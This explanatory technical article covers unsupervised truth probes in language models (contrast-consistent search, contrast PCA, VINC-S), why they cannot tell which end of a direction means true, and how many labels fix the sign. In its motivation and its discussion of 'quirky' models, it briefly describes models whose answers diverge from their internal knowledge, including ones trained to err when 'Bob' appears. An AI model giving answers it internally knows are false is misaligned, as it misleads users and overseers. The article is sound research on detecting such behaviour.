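# The sign problem in unsupervised truth probes: deciding which end of the direction means "true"

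## How a truth direction is found without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state, as the model processes a statement, to estimate whether the statement is true. Most truth probes learn from examples that people have labeled true or false. Unsupervised truth probes work without labels, using the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true to sort statements into two groups with opposite truth values. The sign problem is that this sorting doesn't identify which group is the true one, so someone has to determine that by other means.

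### Activations, probes and the reason to look inside

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, for each position in the text. We can picture this list, called an activation, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single score. A linear probe classifies using only this score, and training the probe does not change the model.

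Such a simple classifier can work because models appear to encode many concepts roughly linearly. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) obtains a direction for correct answers from the average displacement over only fifty labelled examples, with no training.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022), which started this line of research, explains why asking a model what is true can be unreliable. A model trained to imitate human text will reproduce human misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot catch. Labels fail in the second case too, because the same raters would write them. These problems motivate a method that uses neither the model's answers nor human labels.

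Researchers disagree about whether activations hold more information than a model's answers show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions. They measured how well a probe on activations ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and compared this with ranking by the models' own output probabilities. The probe did better on all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

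Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report a more extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe trained with labels on other logical structures reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the same items.

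AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. For example, if two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and −1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. Multiplying every score by −1 then reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.25 becomes 0.75.

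Villuri and colleagues found that the gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO", which can be read without a probe, already had an AUROC of 0.89. Every gap fell on the "YES" side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%, so they did not conclude that the model was hiding its verdict. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008. They also found that ten surface features of the text matched or beat activation probes when models wrote free answers, which casts some doubt on the larger probe advantages reported elsewhere. The argument from training still holds because it concerns models whose training has pushed their answers away from the truth, and a small probe advantage in today's models is weak evidence about those.

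### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, starts from yes-no questions whose answers nobody needs to know. The researcher answers each question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true and the other false. Other opposed labels also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The researcher then feeds both texts to the model and records the activation at the last position of each, written φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

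φ⁺ and φ⁻ now differ because their texts end in different words and because those texts differ in truth. The difference in wording is useless for finding truth and probably the larger of the two, so CCS removes it by normalisation, subtracting from each activation the mean of its own half of the data.

z⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺  and  z⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the mean over all the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but describe this step as less essential. Suppose an activation has just two entries, the first set by the final word (5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and the second by truth (1 for a true text, −1 for a false one). If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the two means are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting them puts every true text at (0, 1) and every false text at (0, −1), so the activations now differ only by truth.

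The example also assumes that "Yes" is not always the right answer. If it were, all the "Yes" texts and their mean would sit at (5, 1), and subtraction would remove truth along with the word. In practice, the effect of an imbalanced training set is harder to predict. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues trained probes on solutions to school mathematics problems, using the model Llama 3.1 8B. When the training set held only correct solutions, CCS did much worse than on a balanced set. When it held only incorrect ones, CCS did as well as on the balanced set or better, which they call surprising.

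Next, a linear probe turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1:

p(z) = σ(θ·z + b)

The vector θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. If these are to be probabilities of truth, they should add up to one, and the consistency term penalises any departure from that:

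consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

Alone, this term has a trivial solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly. So CCS adds a confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two outputs is close to 0:

confidence = (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The confidence term also has a trivial solution, outputting 0 for both texts, but the consistency term rules it out. The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs.

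Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that θ·z + b is 2.2 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and −1.4 for "Are cats mammals? No". Then p⁺ is about 0.90 and p⁻ about 0.20. The consistency term is (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.20² = 0.04, and the loss for the pair is 0.05. The undecided probe, which gives 0.5 to both texts, would have a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25. A probe that gave 0.9 to both texts would have a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

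Training adjusts θ and b by gradient descent to make the average loss small. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which takes no labels. To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates of the same thing:

"Yes" score = ½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

For the cats pair, the score is ½ (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85. Questions that score above 0.5 go in one group, and those that score below 0.5 go in the other.

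That last rule is simpler than it looks. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, pointed out that the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always rises with its input and b is the same for both texts, this happens exactly when

θ·(z⁺ − z⁻) > 0

In the example, 2.2 − (−1.4) = 3.6, which is positive. The constant b cancels out, and the two activations affect the result only through their difference. Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, the probe on one half of the model UnifiedQA gave far more confident outputs than the probe on the other half, but it was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the less confident probe.

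The confidence term blocks the trivial solution and also steers θ towards directions of high variance, and in contrast pairs truth often lies along one of them. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with both terms and with each alone. On Amazon product reviews, the full loss gave 93% accuracy, the confidence term alone 94%, and the consistency term alone 67%. Their explanation for the low score is that a direction along which the activations hardly vary gives outputs near 0.5 for every text, so it passes the consistency test without carrying any information.

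### Contrast PCA

If the decision depends only on the difference z⁺ − z⁻, and truth tends to lie along a direction of high variance, one can skip the loss and use principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues also tried this, under the name CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering, top principal component). A plainer name is contrast PCA.

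The method builds and normalises the contrast pairs as before and takes the difference d = z⁺ − z⁻ for each question. It then finds the unit vector w that maximises the average of (w·d)² over all questions. This is a standard matrix calculation that needs no random starting points. A question goes into one group if w·d is above 0 and into the other if it is below. Zero is a natural boundary because the differences average zero after normalisation. In the two-entry example, the differences are (0, 2) for questions whose answer is "Yes" and (0, −2) for the rest, so w lies along the second axis, which carries truth.

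Contrast PCA needs no consistency loss because the difference already contains one. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the projections of z⁺ and z⁻ onto w. Then

(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2 s⁺s⁻

The two squares reward projections far from zero, much as the confidence term does. The last term rewards projections of opposite sign, which is another form of consistency. With projections of 2.2 and −1.4, the sum is 4.84 + 1.96 + 6.16 = 12.96. If both are positive, it is 4.84 + 1.96 − 6.16 = 0.64. Schouten and Bloem give the general version in terms of variances and covariances, and credit it to earlier work by Belrose and colleagues.

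CCS and contrast PCA can both pick out a feature other than truth if it differs between the halves of a pair and varies strongly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how such features mislead both methods.

### How the two compared

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested both methods on six models and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews and news topics to common-sense reasoning. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They compared the methods with the models' own answers, calibrated by moving the cut-off until half the answers fell on each side. They also trained a logistic regression probe on the labels to serve as a ceiling.

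| Accuracy, % | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Contrast PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Probe with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The means cover five models. They leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For CCS, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labelling the two groups as true and false and counted the one that scored higher on the test set, so the CCS figures apply only when the sign is correct.

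CCS beat the calibrated answers by four points on average, but by under two points when T5 is excluded. The 1.1-point difference between CCS and contrast PCA is slight, given that Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at up to about 0.8. The gap between CCS and the labelled probe is much larger, at 12.5 points. The result closest to the original motive came from a separate test, in which Burns and colleagues placed a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They add that a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may reflect an unfamiliar prompt more than imitation of the wrong answers.

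Later work has not found either contrast PCA or CCS consistently better. Fry and colleagues found average accuracies over five datasets of 73.1% for contrast PCA and 71.1% for CCS. Random directions reached 63.9%, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. Schouten and Bloem found the two methods about equal on most datasets when they read the activation at the answer word. When they read it at the full stop that follows, contrast PCA fell to 51% on statements about which country a city is in, while CCS reached 98%. The activations still contained the truth signal, but it was in the second principal component, which alone gave 97%.

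Both look weaker on newer models and harder material. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS, at the best layer for each task, reached 67% on school mathematics, 63% on a test of common misconceptions and 53% on judging which of two responses is better. A different unsupervised method, which searches for mutually coherent labels, scored 10 to 28 points higher. Canavan and colleagues found no unsupervised technique that worked reliably when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes in general transfer markedly worse to tasks that require a few steps of computation.

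Even when an unsupervised probe correctly separates questions by their answers, it doesn't identify which group is "Yes". A good contrast PCA or CCS probe puts "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" in different groups because their answers differ. In contrast PCA, w and −w give the same variance but opposite assignments, so the method cannot determine which group is which. CCS calls its output a "Yes" score, but Burns and colleagues note that the loss does not specify whether a value above 0.5 corresponds to "Yes" or to "No". Four years later, Canavan and colleagues still had to choose an end for each unsupervised probe. They took the one with the higher AUROC, which can only be computed with the correct answers.

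## Why the method cannot tell true from false

A trained CCS probe consists of a direction θ and a constant b. Reversing the sign of both produces another probe that is just as consistent but gives the opposite answer to every question. A text that scored θ·z + b now scores −(θ·z + b), and because the sigmoid function satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), its probability changes from p to 1 − p.

### The flip in CCS

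After the flip, the consistency term for a contrast pair is

((1 − p⁺) − p⁻)² = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

The two sides are equal because the expressions inside the brackets differ only in sign. In the constructed example "Are cats mammals?", scores of 2.2 and −1.4 gave probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.20. The flipped probe scores the same texts −2.2 and 1.4, which gives 0.10 and 0.80. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, each 0.1 away from 1, so both have a consistency term of 0.01. But the "Yes" score falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The probe's answers to all the other questions flip too, so a probe that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time.

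More unlabelled data cannot break this tie, because each contrast pair contributes the same consistency term under both probes.

### The lopsided confidence term

The confidence term in the original loss differs between the two probes. It squares the smaller of the two probabilities, which gives 0.20² = 0.04 for the first probe and 0.10² = 0.01 for the flipped one. The total loss is therefore 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.02 for 0.1 and 0.8. The flipped probe has the lower loss in this example even though it is wrong, since cats are mammals, but this doesn't show that the loss favors one sign in general.

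A little algebra shows what the loss prefers. For any pair, the loss of a probe minus the loss of its flipped version is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1) × (1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|)

For the cats pair, the difference in loss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The second factor is never negative, so the flipped probe has the lower loss exactly when the original probabilities add up to more than one. Neither factor changes if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so the term favours low probabilities regardless of which text receives them. If "No" had been the right answer and the probe had given 0.9 to the "No" text and 0.2 to the "Yes" text, the original and flipped probes would still have had losses of 0.05 and 0.02.

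Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, treat this as a flaw. They consider a probe that must give the same output k to every text, a case they credit to an earlier post by Roger. Its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. At k = 0.6, which is equally far from undecided, it is 0.40. They see no reason to want this downward bias, and they replace the confidence term with a symmetric one:

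confidence = (min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻))²

The constant probe now has the same loss at 0.4 and 0.6. The loss on the cats pair is 0.02 under both the original and the flipped probe, so the two probes tie exactly.

Even in the original loss, the bias toward low probabilities mostly affects b and not the direction. Suppose that b is 0.4 in the cats example, so that the two activations project to 1.8 and −1.8 before b is added. If we reverse θ but keep b, the scores change from 2.2 and −1.4 to −1.4 and 2.2. This swaps the two probabilities and leaves the loss at 0.05. The original loss is therefore the same for θ and −θ whenever the two halves of each pair are exact opposites along θ, and the bias only pushes b down. Real pairs are not exact opposites, so one direction may give a slightly lower loss on a given dataset. The direction with the lower loss depends on irregularities in the activations,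 and nothing in the loss connects those irregularities with truth.

With the symmetric loss, the sign is effectively random. Farquhar and colleagues started CCS from 50 random points in each setting, with b at zero and the weights distributed symmetrically around zero. Each starting point has an equally likely mirror image, and training from the mirror image leads to the flipped probe. They settled the sign afterwards, as Burns and colleagues had, by checking whether accuracy was above 50%. They also needed this step, which they call truth-disambiguation, for contrast PCA and for k-means, which sorts points into unordered clusters.

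The symmetric loss provably stays the same if one flips the probabilities for any chosen subset of questions, so any yes/no feature can satisfy CCS. A linear probe often can't make such selective flips, because it has only one direction and one constant, but it can always flip every question at once.

### Directions as eigenvectors

Contrast PCA has the same symmetry, with no asymmetric term. It finds the vector w that maximises the average of (w·d)² over the differences d, and replacing w with −w leaves every square unchanged.

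The same fact has a standard form in linear algebra. Let C be the covariance matrix of the differences, a table of how each pair of entries varies together. The vector that contrast PCA finds is an eigenvector of C, which means that multiplying it by C only rescales it:

C w = λ w

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along w. Multiplying both sides of Cw = λw by −1 gives C(−w) = λ(−w), so −w is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. In the earlier two-entry example, half the differences were (0, 2) and half were (0, −2), so the variance is 4 along the second axis and 0 along the first. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) both have length one and eigenvalue 4, so PCA has no criterion for choosing between them.

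Schouten and Bloem showed that CCS is close to an eigenvector problem too. If we leave out b, perfect consistency requires θ·z⁺ = −θ·z⁻, so the projection of the sum z⁺ + z⁻ must be zero. To rule out directions along which nothing varies, Schouten and Bloem look for the one along which the sums vary much less than the individual activations do. When they subtract one variance from the other, the squared terms cancel, leaving only

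2 × average of (θ·z⁺)(θ·z⁻)

The best direction, θ, makes the product of the two projections as negative as possible, and it is an eigenvector of a matrix computed directly from the activations. If the projections are 1.8 and −1.8, their product is −3.24. Reversing θ changes them to −1.8 and 1.8, which leaves the product unchanged.

This version matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts, while the eigenvector gave a single result of 82%. Solving for an eigenvector removes the randomness in the direction, but it still does not determine which end means "true".

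Schouten and Bloem also connect their method to one that looks for a mirror, the flat surface through which each "Yes" activation reflects onto its "No" partner. The formula for a reflection contains the mirror's perpendicular r only in the product r rᵀ, and (−r)(−r)ᵀ is the same matrix. The reflection that swaps true and false is therefore the same whichever way r points.

When an unsupervised method finds several directions, the sign of each one is undetermined. Schouten and Bloem tested Llama-2-7b on statements about which country a city is in, varying both the country and the presence of "not", and found three useful eigenvectors. One separated true from false statements, another tracked whether the statement would be true without any "not", and the third tracked the presence of "not".

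In their analysis of COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the top eigenvector didn't track truth. To interpret its unlabelled ends, they had to read the examples with the largest projections. In an example about a host who served dinner to his guests, the answer in which the guests went hungry had a projection of 3.2, and the answer in which they were gracious had a projection of −2.3. Bad events were at the positive end, but the negated eigenvector solves the same equation and would have put them at the negative end.

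### Why rules about negation are not enough

A different loss built on negation alone would not help. Suppose someone correctly marks a large set of statements and their opposites as true or false, then swaps every mark. Every mark is now wrong, but each statement and its opposite still have different marks, so the loss would be the same for both sets of marks.

Paraphrases should have the same truth value, and they still do after true and false are swapped. If a labeling satisfies a set of rules that only require pairs of statements to match or differ, the swapped labeling satisfies them too, so adding more such rules can't determine which labeling is correct.

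"And" behaves differently. "A and B" is true in only one of the four possible cases, so swapping true and false changes its rule:

| A | B | A and B | A, swapped | B, swapped | "A and B", swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

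The last three columns give the rule for "or". Swapping true and false also turns "or" into "and", which logicians call De Morgan duality.

Joining statements with "and" gives evidence about the sign that negation can't. For example, "Cats are mammals" is true and "22+59=237" is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. If true and false are swapped, the first statement is marked false, the second true, and the joined statement true. This is a contradiction, because "A and B" can't be true if either part is false. Burns and colleagues suggested using this contradiction to find the sign without labels, provided the model can evaluate joined statements.

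Compound statements can fix the sign only if their rule changes when true and false are swapped. The rule for "At least two of these three statements are true" does not change. If two of the three are true, the whole statement is true. After the swap, only one is labeled true and the whole statement is labeled false, which still fits the rule. Training a probe on any number of such statements would still leave its sign undetermined.

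### Labels that leave the sign open

One might expect labelled examples to settle the matter. Whether they do depends on how they enter the calculation, as a method called VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision) shows. EleutherAI, an open research group, developed it as an extension of contrast PCA. It chooses the unit vector w that maximises

wᵀ (α A_conf + β A_inv + γ A_cons + δ A_sup) w

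Each A is a matrix computed from the activations, and the Greek letters are weights the researcher sets. The first matrix rewards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The second penalises differences between paraphrases of the same statement. The third rewards directions along which a statement and its negation move in opposite ways. The method reduces to contrast PCA when the first and third weights are equal and the others are zero.

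The fourth matrix brings in the labels. Let m_T be the average activation of the labelled true statements and m_F that of the false ones. A_sup is the covariance matrix of these two vectors, and its contribution works out, up to a constant factor, as

wᵀ A_sup w = ¼ (w·(m_T − m_F))²

Squaring the difference between the projected averages removes its sign. Suppose the true average projects to 1.5 and the false one to −0.5. The difference is 2 for w and −2 for −w, but the contribution is 1 in both cases. Reversing every label also leaves the matrix unchanged, since exchanging m_T and m_F only changes the sign inside the square. The labels help to find the line along which true and false statements separate, but the result doesn't identify which end of that line means "true".

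EleutherAI notes that eigenvectors are "only defined up to an arbitrary choice of sign". It therefore picks the sign in a separate step, using the AUROC on labelled examples. For plain contrast PCA, it suggests choosing the sign that gives the higher accuracy on the training set.

The vector m_T − m_F points from the false average to the true one, so adding an unsquared w·(m_T − m_F) term would break the tie between w and −w. But the best w would no longer be an eigenvector, and VINC-S would lose the simple solution that makes it attractive. It is easier to keep the eigenvector and flip it afterwards if w·(m_T − m_F) is negative. Both approaches need the labels to enter to the first power.

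In EleutherAI's tests, the labels did little to improve the direction. The test models had learned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. Probes trained on easy questions with Alice then ranked answers to harder questions with Bob. The best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the two averages and 0.611 for contrast PCA. The supervision term was no better than the variance term, which needs no labels. All of these figures depend on the labels to set the sign, and reversing it would turn 0.648 into 0.352.

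### Signs in numerical software

A program that runs PCA returns one of two opposite vectors, so the computation fixes a sign. Most programs compute PCA through the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a data matrix as a sum of terms s·u·vᵀ. For contrast PCA, v is a direction in activation space, and u has one entry for each question, giving the question's position along v up to the scale s. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = u vᵀ, the program can reverse both vectors without changing the term.

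Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, documented how this ambiguity affects data analysis. Two MATLAB functions for computing the SVD gave opposite signs for the first three directions of the same small matrix. In a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries, every number was positive, yet every entry of the first direction was negative. When they recomputed the main patterns in a set of face photographs from different samples, some patterns switched to their photographic negatives. They conclude that "mathematics cannot guide the choice of the sign" and use the data to choose it instead.

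Bro and colleagues' rule (2008) points the direction the way most of the data point. It squares each data vector's projection onto the direction, keeps the projection's original sign, and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, it reverses the direction. This works well for photographs or spectra, whose values are mostly positive. Contrast PCA subtracts the average first, so the projections of its differences average to zero. Bro and colleagues warn that the sign is close to arbitrary for data centred in this way.

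The rule might instead pick up which answer is rarer. Suppose that "Yes" is the right answer to a quarter of the questions, and that before centring the differences project to 2 for those questions and −2 for the rest. The average is −1, so after centring the projections are 3 and −1. The signed squares average ¼ × 9 − ¾ × 1 = 1.5, which is positive, so the rule keeps "Yes" at the positive end. If "Yes" were right for three quarters of the questions, the rule would put "No" there. The full algorithm also compares u with the columns of the matrix, which here are the separate entries of the activations, and whether those entries tend to be positive has no bearing on truth.

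Other software uses simpler rules. By default, the *randomized_svd* function in the Python library scikit-learn makes the entries of u that are largest in absolute value positive, according to its documentation. In contrast PCA, this rule gives a positive score to the question farthest from zero along the direction, whatever its answer. Farquhar and colleagues ran PCA with this library and still chose the sign from the labels.

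The developers of scikit-learn have since changed PCA to set its signs from the entries of the direction itself instead of the projected data, so that all of its solvers give consistent signs (release notes, *Version 1.5*). The old and new rules may disagree, so upgrading the library could reverse a truth probe fitted to the same activations. Dask, a Python library for large datasets, has a similar function called *svd_flip*, and its documentation describes the side it chooses as a "shared but arbitrary half-space".

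Such conventions make results repeatable. Once a researcher has checked that the positive end means "true", rerunning the same program on the same data should put "true" at the positive end again. On a new sample, the sign may flip if the rule depends on one extreme question or one large entry. Storing the direction with its checked sign is safer than relying on the program to reproduce it. After refitting on a similar sample from the same layer, a researcher can keep whichever sign gives a positive dot product with the stored direction, as long as the two lie nearly along the same line.

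## Choosing the sign with a few labelled examples

A stored sign is useful only if someone has checked it once, and this check requires information from outside the activations. The most direct source is a person who knows the answers to a few of the questions. The researcher first aligns the probes' signs so that the probes agree with one another on unlabelled questions, then labels a few questions to decide whether to keep all the signs or flip them all. The researcher leaves those labelled questions out of the test set.

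### Aligning the probes

A project usually produces many probes, because CCS can give a different direction for each random start and researchers often repeat the fitting for several prompt wordings and layers. For example, 10 random starts, 9 wordings and 3 layers would give 270 probes, each with its own unknown sign. We could use labels to orient each probe separately, but if each had a 1% risk of coming out backwards, we should expect two or three backward probes.

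We can remove most of this uncertainty with unlabelled questions. Every probe scores the same questions, so we can compute the correlation between any two probes' scores and multiply one probe by −1 if the correlation is negative. Suppose probe A scores four questions 2, −1, 3 and −2, and probe B scores them −1, 1, −2 and 1. The correlation is −0.98. After the flip, B's scores are 1, −1, 2 and −1, and the two probes split the questions into the same two groups. Aligning every probe with one reference probe leaves a single unknown sign. We compare scores because a dot product between probes from different layers can mislead, since the layers may encode the same feature along different directions.

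How many questions this takes depends on the probes. If two probes have accuracies a₁ and a₂ with the right signs, and their errors are independent, they put a question in the same group with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = ½ + 2(a₁ − ½)(a₂ − ½)

Two probes that are each 75% accurate and make independent errors agree on 62.5% of questions, so about 150 unlabelled questions bring the risk of a wrong alignment below 1%. Two such probes at 55% accuracy agree on 50.5%, and by the same calculation (derived below) aligning them takes about 92,000 questions. Real probes trained on the same activations tend to share errors, which makes them easier to align but also makes close agreement poor evidence that either of them tracks truth.

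Sometimes no set of sign flips makes all the probes agree. For example, three probes might have directions at 0°, 60° and 120° in a plane where the activations vary equally in every direction. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and −0.5 between the outer two, so the outer two disagree. Flipping either outer probe moves the disagreement to another pair, and flipping the middle one makes all three pairs disagree. Probes like these do not all measure one common feature, so a shared sign means little.

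Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components of the contrast differences. To keep the probes from cancelling out, they aligned and added them one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components gave answers that followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. Overall, they found the improvement from ensembling partial and unreliable.

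Principal components are poorly suited to alignment because their scores on the training questions are uncorrelated by construction. Whether a component gets 1 or −1 then depends on the shape of the score distributions, which may have little to do with truth. Probes that have converged on the same feature from different starting points or wordings are much better suited.

### How many labels the vote needs

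The researcher draws k questions at random from the target questions, labels them, and keeps whichever sign gets more of them right. These k questions, called the orientation set, have to stay out of the test set because a sign chosen on the test questions can never score below 50% on them.

Suppose the direction is 75% accurate with the right sign. Each labelled question then votes for the right sign with probability 0.75, and the choice fails if most of the votes are wrong. One label fails 25% of the time. With five labels, the chance of three or more wrong votes is

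10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The risk of choosing the wrong sign falls to 3.4% with 11 labels and 0.6% with 21. An odd number is best, because ten labels, with ties broken by a coin toss, do exactly as well as nine.

A general bound shows how the risk depends on the accuracy a. Consider one particular sequence of r right votes and w wrong ones, which has probability aʳ(1 − a)ʷ. The vote can fail only if w is at least r. Since a is larger than 1 − a, no such sequence is more probable than an even split would be, which is (a(1 − a)) to the power k/2. There are 2ᵏ sequences altogether, so

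P(wrong sign) ≤ 2ᵏ (a(1 − a))^(k/2) = (4a(1 − a))^(k/2)

The quantity 4a(1 − a) equals 1 − 4(a − ½)², and 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ. Substituting gives

P(wrong sign) ≤ exp(−2k(a − ½)²)

This is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for k gives ln(100) / (2(a − ½)²), which is 37 labels at 75% accuracy and 922 at 55%. These numbers are enough, but exact binomial calculations show that fewer would do.

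| Accuracy with the right sign | Labels that give a risk under 1% | Labels the bound asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 12 |
| 85% | 9 | 19 |
| 75% | 19 | 37 |
| 65% | 57 | 103 |
| 55% | about 540 | 922 |

Halving a probe's distance from 50% accuracy roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to choose the sign. At 71.2%, the average accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for CCS, 27 labels are enough. Most of their test sets had 400 questions, so setting 27 aside would have used less than 7% of each.

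Labelling one question at a time is cheaper still. If both signs are equally likely at the start, then after r votes for one sign and w for the other, the odds in favour of the first are

(a / (1 − a)) ^ (r − w)

For a given accuracy, the odds that the leading sign is correct depend only on its lead, which is the number of labels that favour it minus the number that favour the other sign. At 75% accuracy the odds are 3 to the power of the lead, so a lead of five gives 243 to 1. Stopping there leaves a 0.4% risk of choosing the wrong sign and takes about 10 labels on average, compared with 19 for a fixed-size vote that keeps the risk below 1%. At 55% accuracy, keeping the risk below 1% requires a lead of 23, which takes about 225 labels on average. The researcher must therefore assume an accuracy beforehand. A direction that carries no information about truth will also reach a lead of five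 eventually, after 25 labels on average, and the sign chosen will be random.

These figures assume independent votes. Scores for nine wordings of one question are not independent, because a probe that misclassifies one wording will probably misclassify the others. It is better to average the scores over wordings and count the question once. Random mistakes in the labels only increase the number of labels needed. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a direction with 75% accuracy agrees with them 70% of the time, and the bound rises from 37 to 58. More labels do not help if the labels are systematically wrong. Labels from a different kind of question may give the correct sign for those questions but the wrong sign for the target questions.

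### Votes, means and rankings

The majority vote uses only the sign of each score. Two other rules use more information. One reverses the direction if the labelled "Yes" questions have a lower mean score than the labelled "No" questions. The other reverses it if the AUROC on the labelled questions is below 0.5.

The rules can disagree. In a constructed case, a probe gives two "Yes" questions scores of 5 and 4, and three "No" questions scores of 3, 2 and 1. Every score is positive, so only two of the five answers are right and the vote reverses the direction, even though it ranks both "Yes" questions above all the "No" questions. Using the means (4.5 and 2) or the AUROC (1.0) would keep the direction. Scores can shift like this if the researcher normalised the activations with averages from other data.

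Suppose three "Yes" questions score 2, 1 and −9, and three "No" questions score −1, −1 and −2. The vote keeps the direction because it gets five of the six right. The AUROC is 0.67, which is above 0.5, so it also keeps the direction. But the −9 lowers the "Yes" mean to −2, below the "No" mean of about −1.3, so comparing the means reverses the direction.

When the scores are well behaved, comparing means needs the fewest labels of the three methods. Suppose the scores of "Yes" and "No" questions follow bell curves of equal width, placed symmetrically around zero so that the direction is 75% accurate. With five labels of each kind, the vote picks the wrong sign 4.9% of the time and the comparison of means 1.6%. Getting the risk under 1% takes 12 labels in total with the means and 19 with the vote. The AUROC rule seems the best default, because it tolerates outliers and shifts and needs only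 about 5% more labels than the means when the bell curves overlap heavily. Its one practical drawback, which the means share, is that it needs at least one "Yes" and one "No". Five random labels from a balanced set all have the same answer about 6% of the time.

Researchers have mostly chosen the sign using the AUROC or something close to it. EleutherAI used the AUROC for VINC-S. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Alice and Bob models that EleutherAI used. It gives the same rule for CCS and contrast PCA, which is to reverse the probe if its AUROC on a labelled validation set is below 0.5. Mallen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they actually used Platt scaling, which is nearly equivalent but occasionally picks the other sign.

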